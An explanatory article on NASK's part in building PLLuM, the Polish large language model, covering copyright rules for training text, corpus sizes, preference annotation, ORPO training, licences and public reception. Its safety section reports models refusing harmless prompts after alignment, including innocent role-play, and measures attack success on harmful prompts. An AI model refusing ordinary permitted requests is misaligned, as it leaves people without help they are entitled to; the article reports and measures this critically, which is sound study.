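# NASK's role in PLLuM, the Polish large language model

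## The consortium of 2023 and the collection of training text

PLLuM is a family of large language models (programs that read and generate text) made for Polish, and the project that produced them has the same name. Six Polish research institutions built the first models in 2024 for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which released 18 models in February 2025.

NASK, the Research and Academic Computer Network, was one of the six. It is a state research institute in Warsaw that works mainly on cybersecurity and runs one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer security incidents. At the end of 2023 it had 1,187 employees, 103 of them in its research and development centre (NASK, 2024). The institute also had some experience with Polish text, most of it unpleasant. In 2023 its researchers released 24,000 posts and comments from the website Wykop.pl, including material that moderators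 had removed.

### Six institutions and one grant

The idea for PLLuM came from Wrocław. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), the consortium's own account of the project, dates the idea to the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks, several of them in Polish. It performed much worse than the best specialised systems on many of the tasks. Its Polish was uneven, and its answers showed little knowledge of Polish culture and history. In 2023 the university also gained a computing cluster with more than 300 Nvidia H100 processors, enough to train large models.

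On 29 November 2023, the university formed a consortium, which it led. The other members were NASK, the National Information Processing Institute (OPI), the University of Łódź, and two institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences, one for computer science and one for Slavic studies.

The founders gave several reasons for wanting a Polish model. In OPI PIB's *The launch of the first Polish open large language model*, they argued that existing open models had been trained on too little Polish, and that models which "merely adjust themselves" to the language had proved unsuitable for most commercial uses. Wojciech Pawlak, acting head of NASK until the end of that December, cited science, the economy and the competitiveness of Polish firms. Inez Okulska, who led NASK's language engineering department, wanted an open model so that researchers could study why such systems state falsehoods even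 when the facts in their training text are correct. Kocoń and colleagues add the concern that Polish users depended on expensive foreign systems that they could neither audit nor adapt.

The ministry funded PLLuM with PLN 14,504,392, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 16 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), which lists its grants for 2024. OPI PIB's *Responsible development of the PLLuM large language model* gives the same total, a term from 22 January to 31 December 2024, and a share of PLN 2,670,298 for OPI. No project page gives NASK's share. In 2024 the ministry granted NASK PLN 164 million to operate the national education network, more than eleven times the budget of the whole PLLuM consortium.

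The consortium divided the work into seven tasks:

1. drawing up the plan
2. gathering text and getting it ready for training
3. pretraining the base models
4. fine-tuning them and aligning them with what users want
5. making the models secure
6. measuring how well they perform
7. building a trial assistant for mObywatel, the government's app for citizens

Each task had a leader, but neither Kocoń and colleagues nor the members' project pages name them. NASK's *Polish Large Language Model (PLLuM)* describes the year's work as a joint programme, without saying who did what. IPI PAN's *PLLuM* lists one coordinator for each institution (Agnieszka Karlińska for NASK) but no task leaders. The University of Łódź's *Polish Language Model Is Ready! UniLodz Among the Creators of PLLuM* (2025) reports that the university worked in almost all phases and specialised in conversational skills.

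No source shows that NASK led any of the seven tasks in 2024, but it certainly contributed to two. It commissioned the legal analysis for data collection, and its staff handled the sensitive material in the alignment work. It did not supply the machines for pretraining, which ran on the Wrocław cluster and on the Helios cluster at Cyfronet, a computing centre in Kraków.

### What the text was for

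A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure training data in tokens. The number of tokens in a word depends on the tokeniser, which splits up the text. Mistral 7B, a French model, needs about 1.88 tokens for an English word and 3.14 for a Polish one, so it has more to process when it works in Polish.

Jan Kocoń, the project's science director, explains the three stages of training in Science in Poland's *'Polish hat' for any language model was created as part of PLLuM*. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions the way a user expects. Instruction fine-tuning continues the training on example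 requests with good answers. In preference optimisation, people compare several answers to one prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they judged better.

Tens of thousands of examples can be enough for the two later stages, but pretraining takes billions of tokens, and most modern text is under copyright.

### Two sets of legal rules

NASK commissioned a legal analysis of this problem for the whole consortium, but the other members needed their own further review before applying it. The analysis is based on the Polish Copyright Act of 1994. Some text is free for any purpose: statutes and their official drafts, government documents, patent specifications, simple press notices, and works whose authors died more than seventy years ago. For everything else, the lawyers drew up one set of rules for scientific research and a stricter set for open models.

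Under the research rules, an institution may copy published works without permission, wherever they come from. It may copy short works in full, but only fragments of longer ones unless the owner agrees. The copying must serve research and not commercial gain, and only a closed group of identified researchers may have access to the copies, for instance through a login. The law also requires crediting authors where possible. Because there were perhaps millions of texts, the lawyers considered an up-to-date internal database of the works sufficient.

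Much depends on the word "fragment", which Polish law does not define. Kocoń and colleagues conclude that either 10% or 90% of a work may count as a fragment, whereas German law sets the threshold at 15%. Their reading is generous, and they support it with legal commentary rather than a court ruling.

The open-model rules have no such exception. A protected work may be included only if the owner has agreed to it in a licence that specifies the permitted uses, or if the work already carries an open licence whose terms the team has checked. Kocoń and colleagues saw no legal basis in Poland for copying whole works to train generative AI without consent. They took into account a reform that was not yet finished. A government draft of February 2024 would have barred all text and data mining for generative AI, but the version that went to parliament dropped the ban.

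The team could use more of a newspaper's archive for research, for example, than for an open model. For research, it could copy published articles still in copyright without the publisher's permission, as far as each counts as a short work, store them behind a login and record where they came from. It could not use unpublished drafts. For an open model, the team would need a licence from the publisher for the same articles. Without one, it could keep only plain news notices, which copyright does not cover, and articles by authors who died more than seventy years ago. Texts already stored for research would need new permission before the team could use them for the open model.

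Two large Polish media companies, Agora and Ringier Axel Springer Polska, have restrictive terms on their websites, and Ringier expressly forbids scraping to train AI. Kocoń and colleagues think copyright law takes precedence over such terms, at least for now.

The consortium later released, under non-commercial licences, models trained on the full corpus. It is not obvious how a public release fits with a closed circle of researchers. Kocoń and colleagues write that the research exception does not extend to models intended for public deployment. The circle may concern access to the texts, which users of a model do not get, but Kocoń and colleagues apply that reasoning to authors' moral rights.

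### From a website to the corpus

Collection began in February 2024 and training was due to start in June, according to the timetable in *Przyszłość usług publicznych z PLLuM*, a set of ministry slides on gov.pl. When one of the six institutions proposed a website, it registered the site, and data stewards, the staff responsible for the corpus, recorded the amount of text, its format, whether the owner offered bulk access, and the terms on copying. A committee of stewards and AI ethics experts then decided whether to take it. If the text was ready to use, the institution downloaded a sample, converted it to the common format and ran it through a validation program before fetching the rest. Scanned pages and other difficult material went to a partner for text recognition and cleaning, also starting with a sample.

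The cleaning software, Corpus-Tools, removed web addresses, sentences in the wrong language and documents that were too short. It also judged quality with a classifier trained on documents labelled by hand as good or bad. The classifier matched the human labels in 96% of the cases held back for checking. A second filter removed documents with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, because garbled text is hard to predict.

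The software rejected every test document with broken Polish letters, but accepted 27% of those with text-recognition errors and 67% of those with leftover web-page code. Kocoń and colleagues say the leniency towards web-page code was deliberate, to keep the corpus large.

The software then removed duplicates, because models memorise repeated passages more readily. It first deleted identical documents, then grouped documents with a similarity above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept one from each group. Finally, it removed surplus copies of single lines, such as disclaimers and page footers, that recurred more than five times in a batch of 50,000 documents. Filtering and deduplicating all the Polish text took about four days of computing.

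Each finished file went into shared storage with a second file recording its origin and licence. An automatic check looked for missing information and odd statistics, such as very long words or excessive repetition, and emailed the people responsible when it found errors. Stewards also compared the declared licences with the sources by hand.

The consortium approached more than 50 publishers, professional associations and institutions for text that it could not simply download. Szymon Łukasik, the director of NASK's AI Safety Research Center, said in an interview for Science in Poland's *NASK* that the project had agreed with editors to use text archives. NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025) says that the training data was used in line with copyright law or under licence from the owners. No figures have been published for how many of those approached agreed or how much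 text they supplied. They cannot have supplied much text from books, since books account for only about 89 million tokens of the deduplicated corpus, while internet text makes up nearly 99% of the total.

The team added English text, mostly from the open collection RedPajama, and smaller amounts of Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Russian and Belarusian. It filtered out propaganda, particularly from Russia and Belarus.

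### How large the corpora were

The legal rules led to two corpora, a full one for research and a much smaller, openly licensed one for models that companies may use. Their sizes are hard to determine.

| Where the figure appears | Full corpus (tokens) | Openly licensed corpus (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kocoń and colleagues, corpus statistics | 139.9 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Kocoń and colleagues, overview of pretraining | 180 billion | 8 billion |
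| Kocoń and colleagues, account of the base models | about 140 billion | about 30 billion |
| Jan Kocoń in Science in Poland | 150 billion | 28 billion |
| Szymon Łukasik in Science in Poland | about 150 billion | about 30 billion |

The estimates of the full corpus are of the same order of magnitude, but the largest estimate of the openly licensed corpus is six times the smallest, and a single paper gives three different figures for it. The figure of 180 billion tokens for the full corpus does not appear to be a typo, because the team also describes a training run on 1 billion tokens as 0.56% of the full corpus, which implies a total of about 180 billion.

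Kocoń and colleagues give the size of the full corpus after deduplication as 140 billion tokens, but their breakdowns of the deduplicated corpus by subject, channel and style each add up to about 63 billion.

"Token" may also mean different things in different counts. Tokens in the corpus statistics average about 7.1 characters, close to the average word length in the team's test texts (7.3 characters), whereas even the tokeniser that the team built for Polish needs about 2.2 tokens per word. None of the counts comes with the name of its tokeniser, so converting one into another would be guesswork. Kocoń and colleagues call their legal categories provisional, pending further consultation with the ministry, and some of the differences may reflect texts that changed category.

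### The model trained from scratch

By any of these counts, the corpus was small compared with the trillions of tokens used to train leading English-centred models. The team still tried to train a model from scratch. It built a new tokeniser from its own corpus, took the design of Mistral 7B (a model with 7 billion parameters), set the parameters to random values and trained on the full corpus.

The new tokeniser needed 2.19 tokens for a Polish word, about 30% fewer than Mistral's, although it did about 35% worse on English. The model wrote grammatical Polish, but it often invented facts, struggled with the benchmark tasks and performed far worse than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues blame the shortage of text, which was enough for the model to learn the language but not enough for it to learn about the world. A larger multilingual corpus might have helped, but Kocoń told Science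 in Poland that the budget was too small to train a model on one from scratch.

The team therefore continued the pretraining of existing open models, mainly from the French company Mistral and from Meta's Llama family. Early evidence supported this approach. The first PLLuM model, made by further training an earlier Polish adaptation of Mistral 7B, predicted recent Polish articles better than any model the team compared it with. The approach was still a retreat from the hopes of 2023, when the founders had been dismissive of foreign models adjusted to Polish. Instead of a wholly Polish model, they could offer adaptation with much more Polish text.

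As a compromise, the team also tried adding Polish tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. This cut the average number of tokens per Polish word from 4.27 to 3.30 and left the English figure unchanged. The extended models still did worse on benchmarks than models that kept the original vocabulary and were trained on the full corpus. The comparison is not quite fair, because the extended models were trained on at most 10 billion tokens, and the team had no time to repeat the experiment with the full corpus.

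The resulting base models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters. For several of them, the team trained one version on the full corpus and another on the openly licensed one, so the two versions have different licences. Many also went through a short final round of pretraining on roughly 500 million tokens of selected text, example instructions and synthetic questions and answers. These models scored much higher on the team's benchmarks than the others, and the advantage persisted after instruction fine-tuning.

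## Fine-tuning and alignment in 2024

The consortium fine-tuned the base models on instructions to produce what it calls instruct models, then used preference optimisation to turn those into chat models. NASK staff worked on both steps, but the institute's part in the second is much better documented.

### The instruction data

Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, sort the 77,574 training examples by origin. People produced 38,106 of them (49%), either by writing them or by adapting open datasets. The team made another 33,789 (44%) by using templates to turn existing Polish language resources into questions and answers. Other language models generated the remaining 5,679 (7%). Kocoń and colleagues give the same total in one place and 57,940 in another.

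The University of Łódź appears to have led this work. The first 14 of the paper's 53 authors are from the university, including the contact author, Piotr Pęzik. Another 11 are from NASK, but the paper does not break down the examples by institution.

The team kept the share of synthetic data low partly because many models' licences forbid using their output to train other models. It also worried that synthetic text would bring English habits into the model's Polish. An email in the style of GPT-4, for example, opens with a word-for-word translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which Poles would not write. Fewer than 100 emails written by people were enough to teach a model the Polish conventions, such as starting the first line after the greeting with a lowercase letter.

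Training on instructions alone did little for a model's knowledge of Poland. On a test of 600 questions about Polish language and culture, Mistral's own 12-billion-parameter instruct model scored 23.0%. Mistral's base model scored 22.3% after training on the PLLuM instructions, and 56.3% when it had also been pretrained on Polish text. Kocoń told Science in Poland that the project had made a "Polish hat" for any language model, and these scores suggest that most of the improvement came from the pretraining.

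### NASK's annotators

Preference annotation began in September 2024, using consortium staff and outside workers hired through a contractor, KODA.AI. NASK prepared the test for outside applicants, who had to score answers from 1 to 5, justify low scores in writing, correct bad Polish, and write a better answer where the model's was inadequate. Kocoń and colleagues report 70 applications. *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025), the main account of the preference data, reports more than 70 candidates and 31 outside annotators in a workforce of 70. The paper's first ten authors are all from NASK.

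The two papers disagree about the share of annotators who were internal. Kocoń and colleagues put it at about 40%, whereas 31 external annotators out of 70 would make it 56%.

Every annotator, internal or external, first completed a trial of 100 samples for which experts had already settled the answers. Each received a report on their mistakes, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the real data. Kocoń and colleagues do not give the pass mark, and they describe the agreement between annotators as high without giving a figure.

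Only NASK annotators with extra training in ethics and safety handled prompts on controversial, toxic or hostile subjects. Outside workers handled neutral material, such as factual questions and requests to write emails. This rule spared outside workers distressing text and gave the hard cases to people who knew the legal background. The October 2024 version of the data contained about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples.

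It also gave NASK's staff considerable influence over how the models behave. The guidelines called for refusing openly harmful requests with a reason, and sometimes with advice on where to find help, but for giving balanced answers to disputed questions of history or politics instead of refusing them. The chair of the project's ethics committee approved the guidelines, but someone still had to judge which answers were balanced. Seweryn and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect the annotators' values and may give some worldviews too much weight.

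Annotators had to check facts against reliable sources without using a language model. They could skip answers they could not verify quickly. To give annotators answers of widely varying quality, the team collected responses from several open models and instructed some of the models to produce false, rambling or prejudiced ones.

Models wrote most of the answers in the dataset, and Kocoń and colleagues mention prompts that models had paraphrased. Seweryn and colleagues describe the dataset as the product of human annotation, with no synthetic data, but this is fair only for the judgements.

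### From judgements to preference pairs

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotators' judgements took three forms, and each had to be converted into these pairs differently.

In the ranking task, an annotator ranked four answers, which made six pairs. The higher-ranked answer in each pair is the chosen one. If all four answers were unacceptable, the annotator wrote a fifth and ranked it first, which made ten pairs. Ties reduce the number of pairs.

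By October 2024 the team had 8,757 rankings, which gave 55,067 pairs, or about 6.3 per ranking. At six pairs per ranking, the total would have been 52,542. An answer written by an annotator adds at most four pairs to a ranking, so annotators must have written their own answers for at least 632 rankings, or 7%.

In the rating task, two annotators each scored one of two answers to the same prompt, giving 1 to 5 points for each of seven qualities: correctness, language, safety, fairness, length, coherence and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average score became the chosen one.

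A plain average can rank a less accurate answer above a more accurate one. For example, an answer that scores 2 for correctness, 3 for helpfulness and 5 on the other five criteria totals 30 points and averages 4.29. It would beat a correct but clumsy answer that scores 5 for correctness, safety and fairness, 4 for helpfulness and coherence, and 3 for language and length, which totals 29 points and averages 4.14. Seweryn and colleagues later dropped any pair whose chosen answer averaged below 4.5, meaning it lost more than three of the 35 points, and this rule would have excluded the pair above.

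In the dialogue task, an annotator talked to three models at once for 4 to 10 turns and at each turn picked the best reply or wrote a better one, which produced at least two preference pairs per turn. When the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on each kind of data separately, the best dialogue and ranking sets led to similar average scores (79.2 and 78.9), and the ratings led to a much lower one (71.5).

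| Source of pairs | Version 4, October 2024 | Full dataset | Public subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 55,067 | 58,454 | 1,818 |
| Ratings | 2,307 | 9,134 | 500 |
| Dialogues | none listed | 26,808 | 1,989 |
| Total | 57,374 | 94,396 | 4,307 |

The first column comes from Kocoń and colleagues, and the other two come from Seweryn and colleagues. Kocoń and colleagues say in their abstract that the preference dataset has 100,000 examples, but the version they describe in detail has 57,374 pairs. The larger figure is probably a later total, rounded up, that includes the dialogues.

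The two large figures for rankings are not closely comparable. The full dataset has 58,454 pairs from 19,178 prompts, or about three per prompt, as would be expected if the team had paired the best answer with each of the others and ignored how those others ranked.

The public subset, PLLuM-Align, contains less than 5% of the pairs. It is on NASK's page at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, under a licence that allows reuse with credit and on the same terms. Pęzik and colleagues also released 1,278 of the instructions. Outsiders can examine both releases, including what the annotators were asked and how they judged, but cannot repeat the training with them.

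### Training with ORPO

The team's main training method was ORPO, odds ratio preference optimisation, which Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne published in 2024. Some older methods first train a separate reward model to imitate the human judges. ORPO does without one and adds a single term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \left[-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(\text{chosen})}{\text{odds}(\text{rejected})}\right)\right]$$

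The fine-tuning loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable. An answer with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

If a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, their odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and the ratio of those odds is 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, the sigmoid of 0.81 is 0.69, and minus the logarithm of 0.69 gives a loss term of about 0.37. If the probabilities were reversed, the loss term would be about 1.18. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and does so most strongly when the model gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

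Seweryn and colleagues set λ to 0.2. The fine-tuning loss for a probability of 0.6 is 0.51, so the total in the example is 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.58, most of which comes from imitating the good answer.

ORPO's inventors built fine-tuning into the method, so it should not need a separate round of instruction training. Pęzik and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by applying ORPO after such a round, and it outperformed DPO, KTO and PPO. In early tests by Kocoń and colleagues, ORPO gave the strongest safety, while DPO and KTO remained competitive on other qualities.

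The case for ORPO is weaker if safety is not the only aim. Seweryn and colleagues trained four sizes of model with both ORPO and DPO, and each method had the better average score on two of them. At every size, ORPO left far fewer unsafe answers but produced more needless refusals. Dawid Motyka, who co-wrote *PLLuM-Align*, also co-wrote a separate comparison of the four methods in which PPO and DPO were ahead even on safety, and DPO and KTO were ahead on factual accuracy. ORPO was a reasonable choice for a model meant for public offices, but nobody has shown that it is the best method in general.

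### Polish data against English data

The first alignment runs used English preference data that the team had translated by machine and corrected with other models. Human checkers later kept only about 5% of the translated examples. Once enough Polish judgements were available, the team compared four training sets:

- English data only
- the consortium's Polish data only
- the Polish data with repeated answers thinned out
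- a mixture of Polish and English

As the Polish dataset matured, training on all of it consistently gave the best results. Models trained on English or mixed data did well on safety and on set tasks, but their Polish was less natural and they sometimes missed the Polish context. Kocoń and colleagues therefore abandoned the mixtures, but they give no scores for the four datasets, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

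Polish data did not entirely solve the problem. Many of the chosen answers came from models that had learned mostly from English. Pęzik and colleagues found that alignment brought back some of the English punctuation that the handwritten emails had removed. The answers also became longer than necessary.

### The safety test

The developers tested the models on 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones across 14 hazard categories. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

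| Model | Attack success rate (%) | False rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Mistral's instruct model | 21.9 | 0.6 |
| PLLuM 12B non-commercial, instruct | 77.6 | 0.6 |
| PLLuM 12B non-commercial, chat | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's instruct model | 31.9 | 0.6 |
| PLLuM 8x7B non-commercial, instruct | 70.6 | 0.6 |
| PLLuM 8x7B non-commercial, chat | 0.8 | 8.7 |

The fall from 77.6% to 1.0% is so large partly because the starting point was unusually bad. PLLuM's instruct models were built on Mistral's base models, which lack the later training that Mistral gives its own instruct versions, and only about 3% of the human-written instructions dealt with hostile requests. For someone choosing between finished models, the useful comparison is with Mistral's 21.9%, and 1.0% is still a large improvement on that. The two Llama-based chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters,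 each scored 0.8%, against about 20% and 22% for Meta's own versions.

Alignment also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. The 12B model refused about 60 before alignment and 322 after it. The 8x7B model went from about 54 to 845, or one in twelve of the harmless prompts. These prompts cover the same hazardous subjects as the harmful ones, so the models would probably refuse a citizen's question about a passport less often.

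During training, Seweryn and colleagues found one cause of false rejections. The models had begun to refuse innocent role-play because the data contained too many harmful role-play examples and too few ordinary ones, so the team added more ordinary ones. The rates also vary from run to run. Another ORPO run on the 12B model had an attack success rate of 0.3% and a false rejection rate of 6.1%, nearly twice the figure in the table.

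The way the models were tested is a stronger reason for caution than the refusals. The consortium tested its own models, and two of the three researchers who developed the test method were also among the NASK researchers who created the preference data. The training and test prompts may therefore resemble each other more than either resembles what an outsider would try. People did not read the tens of thousands of answers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified them as safe or unsafe, and the consortium used one of its own models to measure refusals.

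Llama Guard may not be the most accurate safety classifier for Polish. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodebska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several classifiers on Polish safety data, and one built on the Polish model HerBERT outperformed a version of Llama Guard, especially on text altered to mislead classifiers. Llama Guard's errors could move the 1% figure up or down, but they are unlikely to account for the gap of more than twenty points between PLLuM and Mistral, since the same classifier was used for both.

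### Factuality and the rival model Bielik

A second evaluation covered the quality of the answers as well as their safety. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Human checkers agreed with its judgments 84% of the time on average, but only 78% of the time on factuality and 63% on conciseness.

PLLuM's 12B chat model had the highest average score across seven qualities, 0.82, compared with 0.74 for Bielik, a rival 11-billion-parameter Polish model from the SpeakLeash group. On factuality, however, Bielik scored 0.88, against 0.76 for PLLuM 12B and 0.68 for PLLuM 8x7B. Bielik also scored slightly higher on correct Polish.

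The averages make PLLuM look somewhat better than it should, because four of the seven qualities concern harm or refusal, which its alignment data targeted. A user who mainly wanted correct facts would have had good reason to prefer Bielik. However, Bielik was much easier to attack, and the same version gave unsafe answers to 29% of the harmful prompts in the safety test.

### The output filter

The consortium also built a filter, called Guard, that checks both users' messages and the model's answers. It combines word lists with three classifiers, for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression, and it masks personal data such as names and telephone numbers. When an answer breaks a rule, Guard can have the model rewrite it or replace it with a refusal. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, 1,000 that the filter should block and 600 that it should let through, and Guard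 classified about 94% of them correctly. Kocoń and colleagues do not name which institution built Guard. Guard is a separate program, so anyone who downloads only a PLLuM model gets the alignment training without the filter.

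## The February 2025 release, its licences and its reception

The Ministry of Digital Affairs released PLLuM on 24 February 2025, about two months later than planned. Notes from Poland's *Poland launches Polish Large Language Model* (2025) reproduces the ministry's post on X with that date. Anyone could try PLLuM in a public chat or download 18 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from the ministry's page on Hugging Face. The ministry had commissioned the project and owned the results, according to Radio Kielce's account of the press conference, *Udostępniono polską sztuczną inteligencję PLLuM*.

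NASK published none of the models itself, though it was about to take over as consortium leader. In its announcement, Szymon Łukasik said that NASK had made a "huge contribution" to checking the answers, thanks to a team of programmers, lawyers and people who had worked with harmful content. NASK also overstated the model's safety by calling PLLuM "safe and free of harmful content". Jan Kocoń told Science in Poland that PLLuM still answered 7% of forbidden questions, down from 60% at the start. The consortium's own safety test also found some harmful answers, putting the figure at about 1%.

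### Eighteen models and three licences

The release contained six sets of models, each with a base, an instruct and a chat model. The details below come from the model card, the description that Kocoń and colleagues supplied with the downloads.

| Set | Source model | Licence | Polish training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 | not stated |
| PLLuM-12B | Mistral Nemo 12B (Mistral) | Apache 2.0 | about 30 billion |
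| PLLuM-12B-nc | Mistral Nemo 12B (Mistral) | CC-BY-NC-4.0 | about 150 billion |
| PLLuM-8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | Apache 2.0 | about 30 billion |
| PLLuM-8x7B-nc | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | CC-BY-NC-4.0 | about 150 billion |
| Llama-PLLuM-70B | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 | not stated |

The 8x7B models contain eight "expert" networks but use only some of them for each token, so about 13 billion parameters are active at a time.

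Apache 2.0 is the most permissive of the licences. A company may build the model into a paid product and keep its own changes secret. A public office may run it on its own servers or pay a contractor to do so, and a researcher may publish an altered version. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The consortium could offer these terms because Mistral had released both source models under Apache 2.0 and the added Polish text came from the openly licensed corpus.

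CC-BY-NC-4.0, a Creative Commons licence, lets people copy and adapt the models if they give credit, but not for purposes aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. Researchers can therefore experiment with the models and publish the results, but companies cannot sell services that run on them. It is less clear whether a public office can use them. Answering citizens' questions for free does not look commercial, but a contractor's paid work on the service might be, and the consortium's lawyers had allowed much of the copying only for research. An office would be safer with the Apache version. Both versions are built on the same source models, so the restriction comes entirely from the training text.

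The Llama 3.1 licence comes with Meta's source models. Companies, offices and researchers may use and adapt the models for free, even commercially, but not for the harmful uses Meta lists. Anyone who distributes an adapted model must display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama", as the consortium did. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 need separate permission, which affects hardly anyone in Poland.

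There is some doubt about whether companies may use the 70B model commercially. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Cześć, jestem PLLuM*, the slides for the launch, seems to group it with the models they may not. The model card gives it the same licence as the 8B model, and does not make clear which corpus either was trained on. The stricter grouping would make legal sense if the 70B model was trained on the full corpus. A company that wanted to sell a service using the model would do well to ask the ministry first.

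### A firm choosing between the 12B models

The commercial and non-commercial 12B chat models have the same source model and number of parameters, so they need the same hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 24 gigabytes of memory. The non-commercial version was trained on about five times as much Polish text. At the press conference, Kocoń said that users could expect "slightly" lower quality from the commercial models.

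The firm should still take the Apache version. Putting the other version in a paid product would breach its licence, and offering the assistant free would probably not help if the aim was to sell the software. The ministry could not easily sell the firm an exception, because the restriction protects publishers and authors whose rights the ministry does not own.

The firm can recover some of the lost quality. It may fine-tune the Apache model on its own manuals and past customer questions, and keep the result private. It can also supply the relevant tax rules with each question, instead of relying on the model's training to cover them.

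On 7 March 2025, the University of Lodz's *Yet Another Success of the UniLodz Scientists* (2025) reported that Comarch, a large software company, would use PLLuM in ChatERP, an assistant for business software, after finding it the most effective of the models the company had tested. This counts in PLLuM's favour because Comarch is outside the project, although the report comes from a member of the consortium.

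### How open the models were

A model's weights are its trained parameters. Someone who has them can run, test and fine-tune the model, but needs the training text itself to check whether it included a particular book or to repeat the training.

The ministry released the weights of all 18 models but not the corpus. Kocoń and colleagues nevertheless describe PLLuM as "fully open-source" and refer to a public release of the models and training data. Open source normally means that anyone may use the work for any purpose, and only the six Apache-licensed models meet that standard. The only training data the consortium has released is small samples of the instructions and preference pairs.

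The consortium had good reason to withhold the corpus, because publishing it would have broken the research rules on access to the copies. It later became stricter about the models too. PLLuM's download page provides for checks on applicants under Article 26² of the copyright act for a non-commercial 12B model from July 2025.

The ministry's slides also promised "no dependence on foreign suppliers". This is fair for daily use, because an office can run the downloaded models on its own machines without sending citizens' data abroad, and nobody can switch them off remotely. But PLLuM's developers started from French and American models and had no say in how Mistral and Meta trained them.

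### The claim of ethical sourcing

NASK and OPI described the data as "ethically sourced", saying the consortium had respected copyright law and owners' licences. OPI added that the non-commercial models, unlike the commercial ones, also used public datasets such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

The consortium had not asked most of the owners of those web pages for permission. "Lawfully sourced" would therefore describe the full corpus more accurately, and even that depends on the consortium's generous reading of the research exception. The claim is much stronger for the openly licensed corpus.

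The team made a serious effort to get permission. In slides from June 2025, PLLuM (2025) lists about 1,700 contacts with publishers and more than 250 meetings. Payment is first on its list of difficulties, followed by publishers' doubts about how their texts would be used, changes in the law, and a lack of replies.

The text that the source models had already been trained on is a bigger problem for the claim. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Centrum Cyfrowe's *AI mówi po polsku* (2024), a report on Polish language models. The full PLLuM corpus, at 150 billion tokens, is about 1% of that, and the openly licensed corpus about 0.2%. These percentages are rough because tokenisers differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

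Meta describes its training text only as publicly available data. Mistral has not published the sources or the amount of text used to train Mistral Nemo or Mixtral. The consortium could therefore vouch only for the text it had added. It could have accounted for all the training text only with the model trained from scratch, which was abandoned.

Disclosure has since improved. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), a summary that the EU's AI Act requires, names the main public datasets used to train three later base models. It also names their source models, but doesn't describe those source models' training data.

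### Errors and comparisons with ChatGPT

Users found mistakes almost immediately. TVP World's *Poland launches new AI chatbot as Polish-language alternative to ChatGPT* cites a TVN24 report that the chatbot had confused the identity of Poland's national prosecutor, whom ChatGPT named correctly. The launch still went better than that of the French model Lucie, which had gone offline a few weeks earlier after telling users that cows lay eggs.

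Kocoń had already told *Gazeta Wyborcza* in January that "PLLuM is worse than ChatGPT." He attributed the gap to size, since the largest PLLuM model had 70 billion parameters and ChatGPT had an estimated 200 billion to a trillion, but he still considered PLLuM a good general-purpose model for Polish. Web search, which ChatGPT had and PLLuM did not, may better explain PLLuM's answer about the prosecutor, because it matters a great deal for questions about who currently holds an office.

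Dominik Skowroński, a management scholar at the University of Łódź, tested PLLuM and ChatGPT with a puzzle. He asked how many socks you must take from a drawer of 24 red and 24 white socks in a dark room to be certain of a matching pair. The answer is three, because there are only two colours. PLLuM answered 25, and ChatGPT got it right. In *PLLuM, or AI in Polish*, published by the university on 20 March 2025, Skowroński considers the defence that PLLuM was built to help offices, not to count socks. He was not much reassured, because official matters can be far more complicated.

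One puzzle is weak evidence about a model, but the failure is relevant to the intended use, because an official deciding which of several rules applies to a case needs a model that can reason as well as write good Polish. Skowroński did approve of the project's focus on official Polish, which he thought companies like OpenAI were unlikely to care about any time soon. His university belonged to the consortium, so he was not a complete outsider.

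### Cost, documentation and Bielik

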